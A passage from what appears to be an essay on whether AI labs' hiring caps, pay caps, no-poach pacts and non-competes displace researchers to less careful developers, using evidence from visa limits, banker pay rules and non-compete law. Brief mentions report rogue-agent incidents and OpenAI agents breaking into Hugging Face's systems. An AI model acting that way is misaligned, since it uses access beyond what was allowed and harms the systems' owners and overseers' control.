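This suggests that where recruits come from matters as well as how many there are, but it doesn't show that the recruits' knowledge was the reason. A company with good prospects attracts both talented workers and investors, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain their results. Their data stop before most companies had adopted generative AI, and include only publicly listed companies, which leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and almost every start-up. The data also exclude moves between regions. Above all, the study measures companies' value and doesn't consider safety. A less careful developer's value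 and the danger posed by its AI could each rise without the other, for example if the developer built better products that were no more dangerous.

The studies don't give a figure for q, but they support the idea that a lab's former staff have a higher q than the applicants it rejects. In some cases, a former employee's q could be well above 1. If a researcher's knowledge of which experiments failed at the old lab saves 20 people at the new one three months each, it saves five person-years of work. A second person from the same team would save much less, because the new employer would already know most of what they know. Such knowledge also goes out of date quickly, so a waiting period might remove much of its value.

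### When AI does much of the research

If AI does most of the research, a few dozen displaced researchers may hardly matter. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates how large an AI workforce a single company could run. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. AI models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that ran for up to eight hours, roughly a person's working day. That works out to the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as human experts would cost about as much to run as today's models.

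Fortune reported in September that OpenAI says it now has an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. The company doesn't yet have a system that can set its own research questions, but it hopes to have one by March 2028. Until then, people still decide what the agents work on, and a good decision affects far more work than it used to.

Cunningham and colleagues list human labor as a possible bottleneck because AI agents may be able to do most of the work but lack research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth an experiment. If so, a lab that adds agents without adding people would gain less and less from each new agent, and a person with good judgment would become more valuable as the number of agents grows.

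AI progress still seems to depend a good deal on people. In one survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's documentation for its Claude Mythos Preview model gives a figure of about 4. Cunningham and colleagues also calculate that for AI progress to keep accelerating without more staff or computing power, each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. A rough estimate puts the actual increase at about 9%, though that figure has been rising.

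A researcher who changes jobs also leaves the old lab's agents behind. If we generously count each of OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday as equal to a person's day, a researcher there produces 4.1 days of work per day. At an employer that can provide only one agent-workday, the same person produces 2, so q is about 0.49. Small developers can rent good models, but the leading labs have stronger ones that they don't sell. Automation could therefore make displacement less harmful when researchers go to small developers, and more harmful when they go to companies with plenty of computing power and strong models of their own.

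Human judgment may also not stay scarce. *TasteVal* (2026) compares the research taste of AI systems with that of human experts, using a score that expresses research skill in terms of computing power. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.0 had to produce at least 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle while an experiment ran. Across four setups, its score rose as it generated more text. When it had to keep thinking, it often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing the results and listed conditions for stopping an experiment early. This suggests that labs can get some research judgment by using more computing power, though doing well on the test is easier than choosing the direction of a real research program.

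If a restraint lasts only a year or two, losing the people who direct research probably matters most. A lab that caps pay is especially likely to lose them, because rivals will offer them the most. A hiring cap that mainly excludes junior people, whose tasks AI agents can increasingly do, might not help rivals much, but then it wouldn't slow the careful lab much either.

### Moving to an open-weight developer

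When a researcher improves a closed model, the benefit goes mainly to one company. If the company publishes the weights, everyone who downloads them gets the improvement, and other developers can build on the model or use its answers to train their own. Developers that are behind benefit most, since a lab with a better model has little to learn from the published one. In this case, measuring only what the researcher adds at the new employer would understate q.

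A company can release a model's weights while keeping its training data and methods secret. Other developers then get the model without the knowledge of how to make the next one.

The main argument for assigning open-weight developers a higher risk ratio k is that they can't withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous, whereas a closed lab can add a safeguard the same day. Mowshowitz holds in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026) that open-weight frontier models are unsafe and that nothing can fix this.

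Supporters of open models reply that outsiders can study these models without the developer's permission, and may find problems that a closed lab would ignore. Safety work spreads as capability work does, so a displaced safety researcher who finds a better way to train an open model could help many developers. Open models also make it harder for a few companies to control a powerful technology.

Both sides have a point, and the balance probably depends on how capable the model is. Outsiders can learn a lot from a model too weak to do much damage. Studying a model that could do serious damage is more valuable, but a single malicious user might cause enough harm to outweigh the benefit. This is another reason to assign a higher risk ratio to a leading open-weight developer than to a trailing one.

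### Whether worried researchers make a lab more careful

Researchers also influence their colleagues. If people who worry about AI risk make a lab more careful, losing them could make a careful lab less careful, and hiring them could make a careless lab more careful.

In August 2026, people who work on AI safety argued about this after a safety researcher at OpenAI proposed a pledge for safety staff at AI labs. Signatories would refuse capability work and any project they didn't think would do more good than harm, even if the lab called it safety work.

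Some people replied that safety staff should quit, because their presence helps the labs build more powerful AI. Others argued that this would backfire, because labs would replace each worried researcher with someone almost as competent and much less worried. They thought that if many had quit years ago, the recent incidents with rogue agents would have happened perhaps a year later, but at labs less willing to disclose them or consider a pause. One person guessed that if only the worried researchers quit, progress would slow by 1% and the field's awareness of risk would fall by 10%.

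Those numbers are invented, and critics objected to the comparison itself because someone who quits could put the same effort into criticizing the lab from outside. Their example was Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and later cowrote the *AI 2027* scenario. They thought he had done more good by leaving than he could have done by staying. Whether it is better to stay or leave may depend on whether the lab's leaders still listen to their staff.

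Displaced researchers go to work for another developer instead of becoming outside critics. The careful lab loses some awareness of risk, which the less careful one may gain. But one hire barely changes the share of researchers who worry about AI risk. If 20 of a company's 100 researchers are worried and it hires one more who is, the share rises from 20% to 20.8%. To make a noticeable difference, a newcomer would need authority over what the company does or an unusual ability to persuade people.

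Researchers worried about safety can also end up increasing capabilities. *What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, argues that people motivated by safety did much of the work that led to ChatGPT. They helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings teach a model which answers to prefer. Several also worked on ChatGPT's direct predecessor, WebGPT, which could look things up online, partly because they hoped it would make models more honest.

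Paul Christiano, who helped develop the feedback method, has said that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead. The essay disputes this. OpenAI had reported that its raters preferred a small model trained with human feedback to a model over 100 times larger that was trained only on examples. This is good evidence that the method made models more useful, but it doesn't show how long OpenAI or a competitor would have taken to develop it without Christiano's group. At a minimum, a displaced researcher's concern about safety is no reason to assume a low q.

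*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, which advises against joining frontier labs, argues that people who plan to do only safety work at a lab misunderstand the lab's priorities. This should be an even bigger problem at a less careful developer, where safety staff have fewer allies.

The best-documented attempt to change a careless developer from inside went badly, if the allegations are true. Devin Kim was one of xAI's early hires in 2024 and soon got a leadership position. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim's lawsuit says that he repeatedly pressed for safety measures on the company's chatbot, Grok, and that his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected them. Kim says Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on AI safety to company leaders. xAI and its owner, SpaceX,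 did not immediately respond to requests for comment. The lawsuit also says that Elon Musk expected the company to do proper safety testing, so the obstacle may have been one manager rather than the whole company.

Other former employees have described similar problems. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* covers a period in which xAI lost half of its founders. One former employee said many people there were disillusioned by Grok's sexual content and lack of safety standards, and another said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". Musk attributed some of the departures to a restructuring. If the former employees are right, such a company may drive out the people who could have improved it, and a researcher who is worried about safety and joins because of another lab's hiring cap may not stay long.

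A recruit from a more careful lab can change a product without making it safer. In February 2025, Grok blocked search results that said Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported that xAI blamed a recruit from OpenAI.

Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, 2024). *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) quotes a former researcher who said that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of highly capable AI had left by that August. *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (Axios, 2026) describes another wave of departures from the company's safety and alignment teams.

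OpenAI nevertheless came second in the summer 2026 AI Safety Index, so losing these people didn't put it among the least careful developers. Their departure may still have done harm. The company might have scored higher if they had stayed, and its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems a few weeks after the index stopped collecting evidence. Leike and many of the others left because they already thought OpenAI was neglecting safety, which makes it hard to separate the effect of their departure from its cause.

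Nobody seems to have documented a case of a researcher moving from a careful lab to a careless one and clearly making it safer. Such cases could exist unreported, because firings and lawsuits make the news but a manager quietly agreeing to delay a release does not. For example, xAI has published a safety framework, and somebody there must have argued for it. But the index's reviewers gave that framework a D, and a lab that turns away worried researchers shouldn't count on them to make their next employer safer.

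## Hiring caps, pay caps and no-poach pacts that bind only some employers

Governments and companies have limited hiring and pay for reasons unrelated to AI, and economists have studied how employers and workers responded. The cases closest to what a careful lab might try are the US limit on visas for skilled foreigners, the pay rules for bankers after the 2008 financial crisis, and a secret agreement among Silicon Valley companies not to recruit each other's staff.

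### Hiring caps

Suppose a careful lab that would have hired 100 researchers this year stops at 80. The 20 people it turns away take their next-best offers. If one of them goes to OpenAI, and OpenAI has a fixed number of openings, someone else misses out on that job and might go to Meta. The chain continues until it reaches an employer willing to create an extra post or a person who leaves the field. A rejected applicant who joins a fairly careful company can therefore cause a much less careful one to gain a researcher. As long as AI developers are growing quickly, most of these chains are probably short, because almost any developer will create a post for a good candidate.

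The best-studied hiring cap is the limit on H-1B visas, which American employers need to hire many foreign graduates for specialized jobs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Measuring the Impacts of the H-1B Visa Program on Foreign Labor Markets* (2025), companies can hire up to 65,000 new H-1B workers a year, plus 20,000 who have a master's degree or higher. Universities and nonprofit and government research organizations are exempt. Congress had temporarily raised the main limit to 195,000, but it returned to 65,000 in 2004.

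Glennon (2020), in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, studied how 2,263 American multinationals reacted. Some had relied heavily on H-1B workers in 2001, when there were enough visas for everyone, and others had used none. After 2004 the heavy users increased employment at their existing foreign subsidiaries by 27% more than the non-users did.

The heavy users might have expanded abroad anyway, so Glennon also studied the visa lotteries of 2007 and 2008, when the government received far more applications than it had visas and chose among them at random. The average multinational won about half the visas it applied for, and luck determined which companies won a larger or smaller share. For each position that a company couldn't fill because it lost the lottery, it added about 0.42 jobs abroad. Companies that already operated in at least 15 countries added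 0.93.

Much of the growth was in China, India and Canada. Workers from China and India accounted for 85% of H-1B petitions, so a company that expanded there could hire similar people in their home countries. Canada is close to the US and had much looser rules for skilled immigrants, so companies could often employ the foreigners they had wanted to bring to the US there instead. At existing subsidiaries, all the extra jobs that Glennon could attribute to the cap were in research and development.

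In carbon-leakage terms, the US was the covered area and 42% of the jobs leaked out of it, but they stayed within the same companies. If a US law capped the number of researchers at Google's American offices and Google hired in London or Toronto instead, the work would presumably be about as careful as before, so the risk ratio k would be 1. If the researchers were also equally productive there, a cap would achieve 58% of the intended reduction in capability work at an average multinational, but only 7% at the most international ones. A national cap on a global company is therefore unlikely to backfire in this way, but it may not achieve much unless it applies to the company's staff worldwide.

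Glennon regards 0.42 as a lower bound because it leaves out subsidiaries that companies opened in new countries, companies founded after the visa limit tightened, and foreign companies. Leaving out foreign companies matters most for AI, because they correspond to the rival developers that hire the people a careful lab rejects.

Some evidence on rival employers comes from Canada. In 2017 the first Trump administration made it harder to qualify for an H-1B visa, and denials rose 41% from one quarter to the next. A 2024 study by Brinatti and Guo, summarized by the Congressional Research Service, estimates that Canada received one extra application for permanent residence for every four denials. Canadian companies that were used to hiring immigrants and employed many computer specialists, whether multinational or purely Canadian, hired more immigrants. They also hired about one additional Canadian-born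 worker for every two additional immigrants. If AI start-ups hire in the same way, a displaced researcher could enlarge a rival's staff by more than one person, though the additional hires would increase the field's total only if they came from outside it.

Adding the Canadian figure of 0.25 to Glennon's 0.42 would be a mistake, because they cover different years and both could count a person who moved to Canada to work for an American company's subsidiary. The Canadian figure also counts applications for residence, which are not quite the same as workers. It probably understates leakage between AI labs, because people who couldn't get an American visa had to emigrate somewhere else or stay where they were, while a researcher whom Anthropic turns down in San Francisco can often join a competitor in the same city.

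The companies in Glennon's study also looked for a way around the limit because they still wanted the people they couldn't hire. A lab that caps its own hiring for safety reasons has no such motive, even if some of its team leaders do. Glennon's results are therefore more relevant to legal caps than to voluntary ones, while the Canadian results are relevant to both. Glennon also found that offshoring accelerated over time, which suggests that a one-year cap would shift less hiring elsewhere than a ten-year cap.

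Small companies may find a legal cap hardest to get around. *Skilled Immigration Frictions as a Barrier for Young Firms* cites a 2011 government report that found most large companies had other, more expensive ways to hire their preferred candidates when visas ran out. Young companies complained more about the restrictions. A cap on research hiring at every AI company could likewise slow start-ups more than the large labs that worried lawmakers most.

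### Caps on capability roles only

A lab with a general hiring cap also turns away safety researchers. It can avoid this by capping only capability roles, but then it has to decide which roles those are.

The simplest way to evade a cap on hiring capability researchers is to give them other job titles. A lab can also keep the titles accurate and use internal transfers. For example, it could hire 50 safety researchers, as the cap allows, and then move 50 of its existing safety staff to capability teams. The new hires would all do safety work, but the capability teams would still grow by 50. The cap therefore has to cover internal transfers as well.

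Some of the relabeling would be sincere. Researchers who wanted to make models safer helped develop the training method behind ChatGPT, and an honest lab would probably have classified them as safety staff. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it safer and more useful. When a role could reasonably go in either category, a manager who needs more people has a reason to choose the one without a hiring cap.

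Immigration officials have faced a similar problem. H-1B visas are only for "specialty occupations", so the number of people who qualify depends on how officials define the term. As part of the 2017 changes, they stopped presuming that an entry-level programming job counted, according to the Congressional Research Service. Officials can examine each petition and reject it. A lab that polices its own cap has no outside reviewer unless it invites an auditor, who would need to know what people actually do at work.

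Relabeling weakens a hiring cap but doesn't change its break-even leakage rate. If a cap rules out 100 capability hires and the lab brings in 60 of those people under other titles, only 40 have to look for work elsewhere, so the cap's benefit and the harm from displacement both shrink by 60%. If the lab relabels all 100, the cap has no effect. Someone who thinks rival developers are far more dangerous might prefer a cap weakened this way to one that works. But relabeling would also make it impossible to tell from a lab's published staff numbers how much safety work it does, and outsiders might credit the lab with restraint it hasn't shown.

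### Pay caps

A pay cap limits what a lab pays each researcher, but not how many researchers it employs. Suppose a careful lab pays nobody more than $1 million a year. Someone whose best outside offer is $800,000 has no financial reason to leave. Someone with an offer of $1.5 million gives up $500,000 a year by staying, and someone with an offer of $5 million gives up $4 million. The people with the most to gain from leaving therefore tend to go first.

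The lab can then fill their posts with people who will work for less than $1 million, so its headcount may not change. Suppose it loses a researcher who contributed 5 units of capability work to a less careful rival, and hires a replacement from the rival who contributes 1 unit. If everyone is half as productive at the rival, the careful lab has lost 4 units and the rival has gained 2. A count of researchers would show no leakage, but if each unit of work at the rival is four times as risky, total risk rises by 4 units. For pay caps, comparing what people contribute therefore makes more sense than counting them.

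The largest experiment with limiting pay is the EU's cap on bankers' bonuses. Since 2014, banks have not been allowed to pay senior managers and other staff who take large risks a bonus bigger than their salary, or bigger than twice their salary if shareholders agree. The cap was meant to make reckless bets less rewarding, and the industry warned that its best people would leave.

*Compensation Regulation in Banking* (Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner, 2023) found that turnover rose significantly on average, but that chief executives at poorly performing banks accounted for the increase. That looks more like boards removing unsuccessful managers than talented people leaving for better jobs. A 2019 draft, which covered the executive directors of 45 major EU banks from 2010 to 2016, also found no sign that the more skilled or experienced executives were more likely to leave.

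The draft reports where departing executives went, though its figures cover the years before the cap as well as after it. About 27% became executives at another bank or company. Another 20% became senior managers, partners or advisers, or worked for themselves. Colonnello and colleagues concluded that most of those who left ended up in worse jobs, so they probably didn't leave for better offers.

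So few people left mainly because banks raised salaries to make up for the smaller bonuses. For example, a possible bonus of €3 million on a salary of €1 million is over the limit. The bank can comply by raising the salary to €1.5 million and limiting the bonus to €2.5 million, provided shareholders have approved the higher ratio. The executive can still earn €4 million, and more of it is guaranteed. The draft reports that the expected pay of affected executives did not change significantly.

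Banks also tried relabeling pay. According to GlobalCapital's *Europe's bonus cap has weakened the banks*, they briefly paid "allowances", something between a salary and a bonus, until the European Banking Authority stopped this. AI labs would have even more room to relabel because they pay researchers partly in shares. A lab that capped salaries could give out more stock instead. A cap would have to cover total pay to displace anyone or slow the lab down.

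The bonus cap caused no exodus, but it seems to have failed at its main purpose of reducing risk-taking. Colonnello and colleagues found no such reduction, though they call their evidence only suggestive. Koetter, in *Study on Europe's top bankers*, argues that the EU should abolish the cap because a guaranteed salary acts like insurance, paying bankers whether or not their decisions work out. A restraint that drives few people away may therefore still fail to reduce risk.

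The finding that few bankers left is also weaker than it sounds, because the cap required little change at most banks. In 2013, only 24 executives in the sample, at nine banks, had contracts above the 200% limit. *Deregulating Banker Pay* (De Angelis, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) says that the cap was a serious constraint in the UK but not at most banks elsewhere in the EU.

The UK abolished the cap in October 2023. De Angelis and colleagues found that over the next two years, total pay for top managers at British banks rose about 18.7% relative to that of their counterparts at EU banks. If this rise simply reversed the cap's effect, the cap had been holding their pay down by about 16%. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that banks fully compensated their executives for the cap, although the finding covers later years and a single country.

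De Angelis and colleagues think the cap had reduced competition between banks for managers, since no bank could lure one away with an enormous bonus. They acknowledge that powerful executives may instead have used the rule change to pay themselves more. But pay also rose among other senior managers (about 47 at the average British bank), which executives' self-interest doesn't easily explain.

This suggests that a pay cap drives away fewer employees when it binds all the main competitors. While the bonus cap was in force, a banker who moved from one London bank to another would have faced the same limit. If only one AI lab capped pay, a researcher could escape the limit by moving to any other employer.

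The pay rules for American banks and carmakers rescued by the government are closer to the case of a single lab. The Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) put the strictest limits on seven companies that had received exceptional help, while their competitors could mostly pay what they liked. A Treasury official, Kenneth Feinberg, set pay for the top employees. The Congressional Oversight Panel (2011) reported that total pay for the 25 highest-paid people at each company fell by an average of 54.8% between 2008 and 2009, and by 85.6% at one company.

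Many people predicted that these executives would leave. Allen (2010), in *Despite Pay Limits, Executives Remain at Bailed-Out Firms*, reported that 84% of those whose pay Feinberg had cut in October 2009 were still with their companies early the next year. Fewer had left than predicted, but 16% is a lot to lose in less than six months. At that rate, at least 29% would have left within a year. Some of those who left would have done so without the pay cuts, because their companies had nearly collapsed.

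Allen mentions the weak economy and loyalty as possible reasons more people didn't leave. A careful lab might be able to count on loyalty, but not on a weak job market. In 2009 few banks were eager to hire the executives of failed competitors, whereas AI companies are competing hard for researchers.

Feinberg's limits were also looser than they looked. SIGTARP, the rescue program's official watchdog, found that he still approved packages worth millions. Feinberg said that the companies had pressed him to allow enough pay to keep executives from quitting, and that Treasury officials wanted the companies to stay competitive so they could repay the government. A lab's leaders would face the same pressure when a rival made an offer to someone hard to replace. If they exempted the strongest researchers, the cap would displace fewer people but would also lose much of its effect on the lab's progress.

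Some companies escaped the limits by leaving the program. In testimony to the Senate banking committee, Hyde (2012) said pay was an important factor in Bank of America's decision to repay its rescue money. One of the bank's former executives said the bank had done everything possible to escape the pay rules. A voluntary pact among AI labs would be at least as easy to leave, and the lab that had to match the highest outside offers would have the strongest reason to leave first. The remaining members would then have another competitor that the pact didn't bind.

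Comparisons across all the banks are harder to interpret. Banks that took rescue money lost more executives than banks that turned it down, but banks in trouble tend to replace their managers regardless of the pay rules.

Somewhat better evidence of voluntary departures comes from the UK, which introduced a pay code for banks in 2010, before the bonus cap. The code required banks to delay part of each bonus for at least three years. Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, found that chief executives then left British banks voluntarily more often than they left other British companies. A delayed bonus is worth less than an immediate one, so this fits the prediction that people leave when their pay falls behind. However, banking after the crisis was unpleasant in other ways, and comparing banks with companies in other industries can't fully separate their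 effect from the code's.

Ireland used to have a much stricter rule, under which executives at the banks it had rescued could earn no more than €500,000. The government lifted it for Bank of Ireland in late 2022 and for AIB, another rescued bank, in 2025. Guerdon Associates' *Evidence of executive turnover due to banking pay regulation* (2021) describes how Bank of Ireland lost its finance chief to a job outside Irish banking and blamed the limit. The bank wanted looser rules, so it had a reason to blame the limit, and one departure proves little. A finance chief can work in almost any industry, so a pay cap in banking may push some people out of banking altogether. But most AI researchers who want similar work at similar pay have to go to another AI developer.

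### No-poach pacts

Under a no-poach pact, people who would have moved from one member to another mostly stay where they are. Members can pay less because they no longer have to match each other's offers. Offers from companies outside the pact then look better, and some people take them.

Suppose two careful labs employ 500 researchers each, and 40 people a year would normally move between them. After the labs sign a no-poach pact, 30 of the 40 stay where they are and 10 join a less careful competitor instead. The competitor gains all 10 researchers that the two labs lose, so the leakage rate is 100%. The 30 who stay continue to do capability work.

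A pact like this has a serious flaw as a safety measure, because it doesn't make members do less capability work. Their staff shrinks only when people leave for competitors, so the leakage rate is 100%, and the pact lowers risk only if q × k is below 1, meaning that displaced researchers add less risk at the competitor than they would have at the careful labs. The pact could also slow progress by keeping one member's discoveries from reaching the other, but members might spend the money they save on more computing power. A pact makes more sense alongside a hiring cap, to stop members from taking each other's staff as they shrink.

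In the 2000s, several Silicon Valley companies, including Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe, made agreements not to approach each other's employees. The companies took these agreements seriously. Gibson's talk slides for *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley* reproduce a 2005 exchange in which Apple's Steve Jobs asked Google's Eric Schmidt to have a recruiter stop contacting Apple staff. Schmidt apologized and promised to fire the recruiter within the hour, and Jobs replied with a smiley face.

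*Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley* (Gibson, 2024) uses the US Department of Justice's investigation to estimate how the agreements affected pay. Labor market conditions did not determine when the investigators stepped in, so changes in pay at the companies involved, compared with changes at similar companies, should mostly reflect the end of the agreements. Using salaries that employees had reported on Glassdoor, Gibson found that the agreements had reduced salaries by 5.6% on average and had also lowered stock bonuses and job satisfaction.

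This came to around $28,000 per worker over five years, according to the Upjohn Institute's *Tech industry 'no-poach' agreements hurt worker pay and satisfaction*. Total losses were at least $3.1 billion, while the companies paid $435 million in damages. Gibson considers such totals a minimum because they leave out lost stock and the cost of longer job searches, according to IZA, a labor economics institute that published an earlier version of the research.

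Gibson also found, in a preliminary 2019 draft, that the agreements reduced how often workers changed jobs. This supports the argument's first step, that members' staff mostly stay where they are, because mobility would not have fallen if outsiders had immediately hired everyone who could no longer move between members.

Facebook was outside Google's no-poach agreements and continued to hire Google's engineers. Sheryl Sandberg, who had moved from Google to Facebook in 2008, refused when Google asked Facebook to limit its recruiting. In November 2010, Google announced a raise of at least 10% for all its employees, which many observers took to be a response to Facebook. The raise may also have been a response to competition from companies that had previously avoided recruiting Google's staff, since Google and five other companies had settled with the Department of Justice less than two months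 earlier and promised to end their agreements.

Nobody seems to have estimated how many engineers joined Facebook because of the agreements. Facebook was growing fast, its shares were about to become extremely valuable, and many of Google's engineers would have wanted to go there anyway. But the episode shows that a member of such a pact can lose much of what it saves. An outsider can push up pay for everyone at the company without hiring a large share of its staff, because the company has to worry about all the people who could leave next.

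The same discount would amount to much more money at an AI lab. If a pact lowered pay by 5.6%, a researcher who would otherwise earn $2 million a year would lose $112,000. A competitor could make an attractive offer by paying the full $2 million. Few people would give up AI research over a loss of that size, so most of those who left would probably go to another developer.

American law is a further obstacle. Courts generally treat an agreement between competing employers not to recruit each other's staff as illegal in itself, so nobody has to prove it did harm. Since 2016, the Department of Justice has said that it may prosecute such agreements as crimes. Courts make an exception for restrictions that are reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project, such as a rule against recruiting a partner's engineers during a collaboration. They generally treat agreements between competitors to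 cap salaries the same way. No court appears to have decided whether AI safety could justify a hiring pact, and the closest precedent is unfavorable. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that engineers could ban competitive bidding because low bids might lead to unsafe buildings. A lab that decides on its own to hire fewer people or pay them less avoids this problem because it has made no agreement with a competitor.

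### How far the cases carry over to AI labs

In the visa and banking cases, employers worked around the rules as far as the wording allowed. Multinationals hired abroad because the visa limit applied to jobs in the US, and banks raised salaries because the bonus limit applied to the ratio of bonus to salary. Both responses reduced displacement to other employers but made the rules less effective. If a government forced a hiring limit on reluctant AI labs, they would probably do much the same.

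A lab that limits its hiring for safety reasons should be less inclined to evade the limit. The Silicon Valley companies wanted their agreements to work and enforced them strictly, even though the agreements were secret and illegal. Willing labs could probably enforce a legal limit at least as well. But a strictly enforced limit would turn more people away, and more of them would go to competitors. The displacement problem is therefore worst for a sincere lab acting alone, and none of the cases closely matches that situation.

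AI researchers also have far more alternatives than bank executives had in 2009, so it would be risky to infer from the low number of departures in banking that researchers would stay. But some researchers have moral reasons to prefer one AI lab to another, and bank executives had no obvious reason of that kind to prefer a particular bank.

The studies also measured different things. Glennon counted jobs inside the same companies, Colonnello and colleagues counted departures, and Gibson measured pay. None estimated how many extra people a competitor employed because of the restraint, which is needed to calculate the leakage rate. The Canadian study comes closest, but its figure of one application for every four refusals probably understates the leakage that would occur between neighboring labs.

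A lab could get a better estimate by copying the visa lottery. A lab that caps its hiring at 80 will usually have more than 80 good finalists, and it can't reliably tell the 75th from the 95th. It could draw lots among the 40 or so near the cutoff, offer jobs to half of them, and check a year later where everyone works. Because chance decided who got an offer, any difference between the two groups would be due to the lab's decision. If 12 of the 20 finalists without offers had joined less careful developers, compared with 2 of the 20 with offers, the cap would have sent about 10 of the 20 there. This wouldn't show how many researchers those developers gained overall, since they might otherwise have hired someone else. Twenty people per group is also too few for a precise answer, but repeating the lottery for several years or pooling results from several labs would narrow the range.

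## Non-competes, waiting periods and limits on working abroad

A no-poach pact binds only the labs that join it, so other developers can still recruit the members' staff. A non-compete clause binds the researcher instead. Someone who has signed one can't join any rival for a set time after leaving, including a rival that refused to join a pact or didn't exist when the researcher signed.

But a non-compete binds only people who have worked for the lab. If a lab cuts its intake from 100 researchers to 80, the 20 it turns away have not signed one and can start at xAI the next week. Non-competes are therefore of little use alongside a hiring cap. They make more sense alongside a pay cap, which mostly displaces existing staff. Even then, they could also cause displacement, because researchers who dislike the clause can move to places where courts won't enforce it.

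### Michigan's accidental experiment

The best evidence that people do this comes from *Regional disadvantage* (Marx, Singh and Fleming, 2015). A 1905 Michigan law had made non-competes void. In 1985 the state legislature passed an antitrust act that repealed this law and several others, apparently without anyone intending to change the rules on non-competes. Existing clauses became enforceable, and many companies probably already had them, since employers often include non-competes even where courts ignore them.

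Marx and colleagues reconstructed inventors' careers from US patents, which list each inventor's employer and home town. They compared inventors in Michigan with similar inventors in the ten states, including California, that never enforced non-competes during the period. An inventor counted as having moved if their next patent came from a different employer in a different state among those ten. The study left out anyone who first patented after the change, because the new law might have affected where they started their careers.

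The table gives the percentage of patents that record such a move, for 1975 to 1996.

| Inventors | Michigan, before | Michigan, after | Comparison states, before | Comparison states, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Above the median for citations | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| At or below the median for citations | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Above the median for collaborators | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
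| At or below the median for collaborators | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

Michigan's emigration rate rose by a third while the rate in the comparison states fell by a third, so Michigan's rate doubled relative to theirs. The absolute effect is tiny, at about 15 extra moves per 10,000 patents, and only about 50 of the 23,351 patents in the sample record a move. Almost half the effect comes from the fall in the comparison states, so the estimate relies heavily on the assumption that Michigan would otherwise have followed the same trend.

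Several checks support the result. Moves from Michigan to states that enforced non-competes became less common, which a general exodus from a declining industrial state wouldn't explain. Moves to non-enforcing states didn't increase significantly among inventors in Ohio, which had similar economic troubles, or among Michigan inventors whose employer transferred them. The result also holds without the moves to California, so Silicon Valley's growth alone doesn't explain it. When Marx and colleagues repeated the Ohio test on every other state with a substantial number of patents, none showed a significant increase.

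Marx and colleagues conclude that the clauses especially drove out the most valuable inventors. Among inventors with many collaborators, the raw rate of leaving Michigan more than doubled, while it fell slightly among less connected inventors. The evidence for highly cited inventors is weaker. Their rate in Michigan barely rose, and they stand out only because the rate for similar inventors in the comparison states fell sharply. California and Connecticut account for most of that fall. Without those two states, highly cited inventors do leave Michigan at a higher rate after the change, while the others don't. But with so few moves, the differences between the groups are well within the margin of error.

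If the finding about collaborators is right, it is bad news for a lab that wants to keep its staff this way. Well-connected people hear about more jobs and get more offers, and their former colleagues may follow them.

### What California's law means for AI labs

California has refused to enforce non-competes since 1872. Its courts also refuse to enforce clauses signed in other states, as they did in 1998 for someone who had left a Maryland company. Marx and colleagues describe an engineer at an internet-search company in New York who got an offer from a competitor with an office nearby. After the engineer's employer threatened to sue, the competitor moved the job to California.

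Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so Anthropic couldn't use a non-compete to keep its San Francisco researchers from joining Meta. It could move its most sensitive work somewhere that enforces non-competes, but the Michigan study suggests that some of its best-connected people would then leave for California, where both more and less careful developers would want to hire them. A federal law could override the state's rule, but Californian politicians and technology companies would probably fight it because many people credit the rule with some of Silicon Valley's success.

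People sometimes obey clauses that no court would enforce. Marx and colleagues cite research finding that 58% of the California companies in a sample of listed firms used non-competes, even though the state does not enforce them. An unenforceable clause could therefore prevent some displacement, but only by misleading researchers about their rights. Researchers with several lucrative offers can afford lawyers who would tell them the clause is unenforceable.

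### Google DeepMind's paid waiting periods

Britain enforces reasonable non-competes, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. DeepMind reportedly bars some AI researchers from joining rivals for six to twelve months and pays their normal salaries during that time (Nolan, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, 2025). TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025) adds that the clauses particularly affect people on key projects such as Gemini, and that some senior researchers spend a full year on "garden leave", paid but not working.

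Researchers complained bitterly about the clauses, even though they would be paid for a year without working. Business Insider, which reported on the clauses in April 2025, quoted a former employee who thought few companies would want to hire someone who couldn't start for a year, because a year is a very long time in AI. Nando de Freitas, a Microsoft executive who used to work at DeepMind, wrote that DeepMind staff regularly contacted him in despair to ask how to escape their contracts. Microsoft competes for the same staff, so he wasn't a neutral observer. Google defended the clauses as standard practice.

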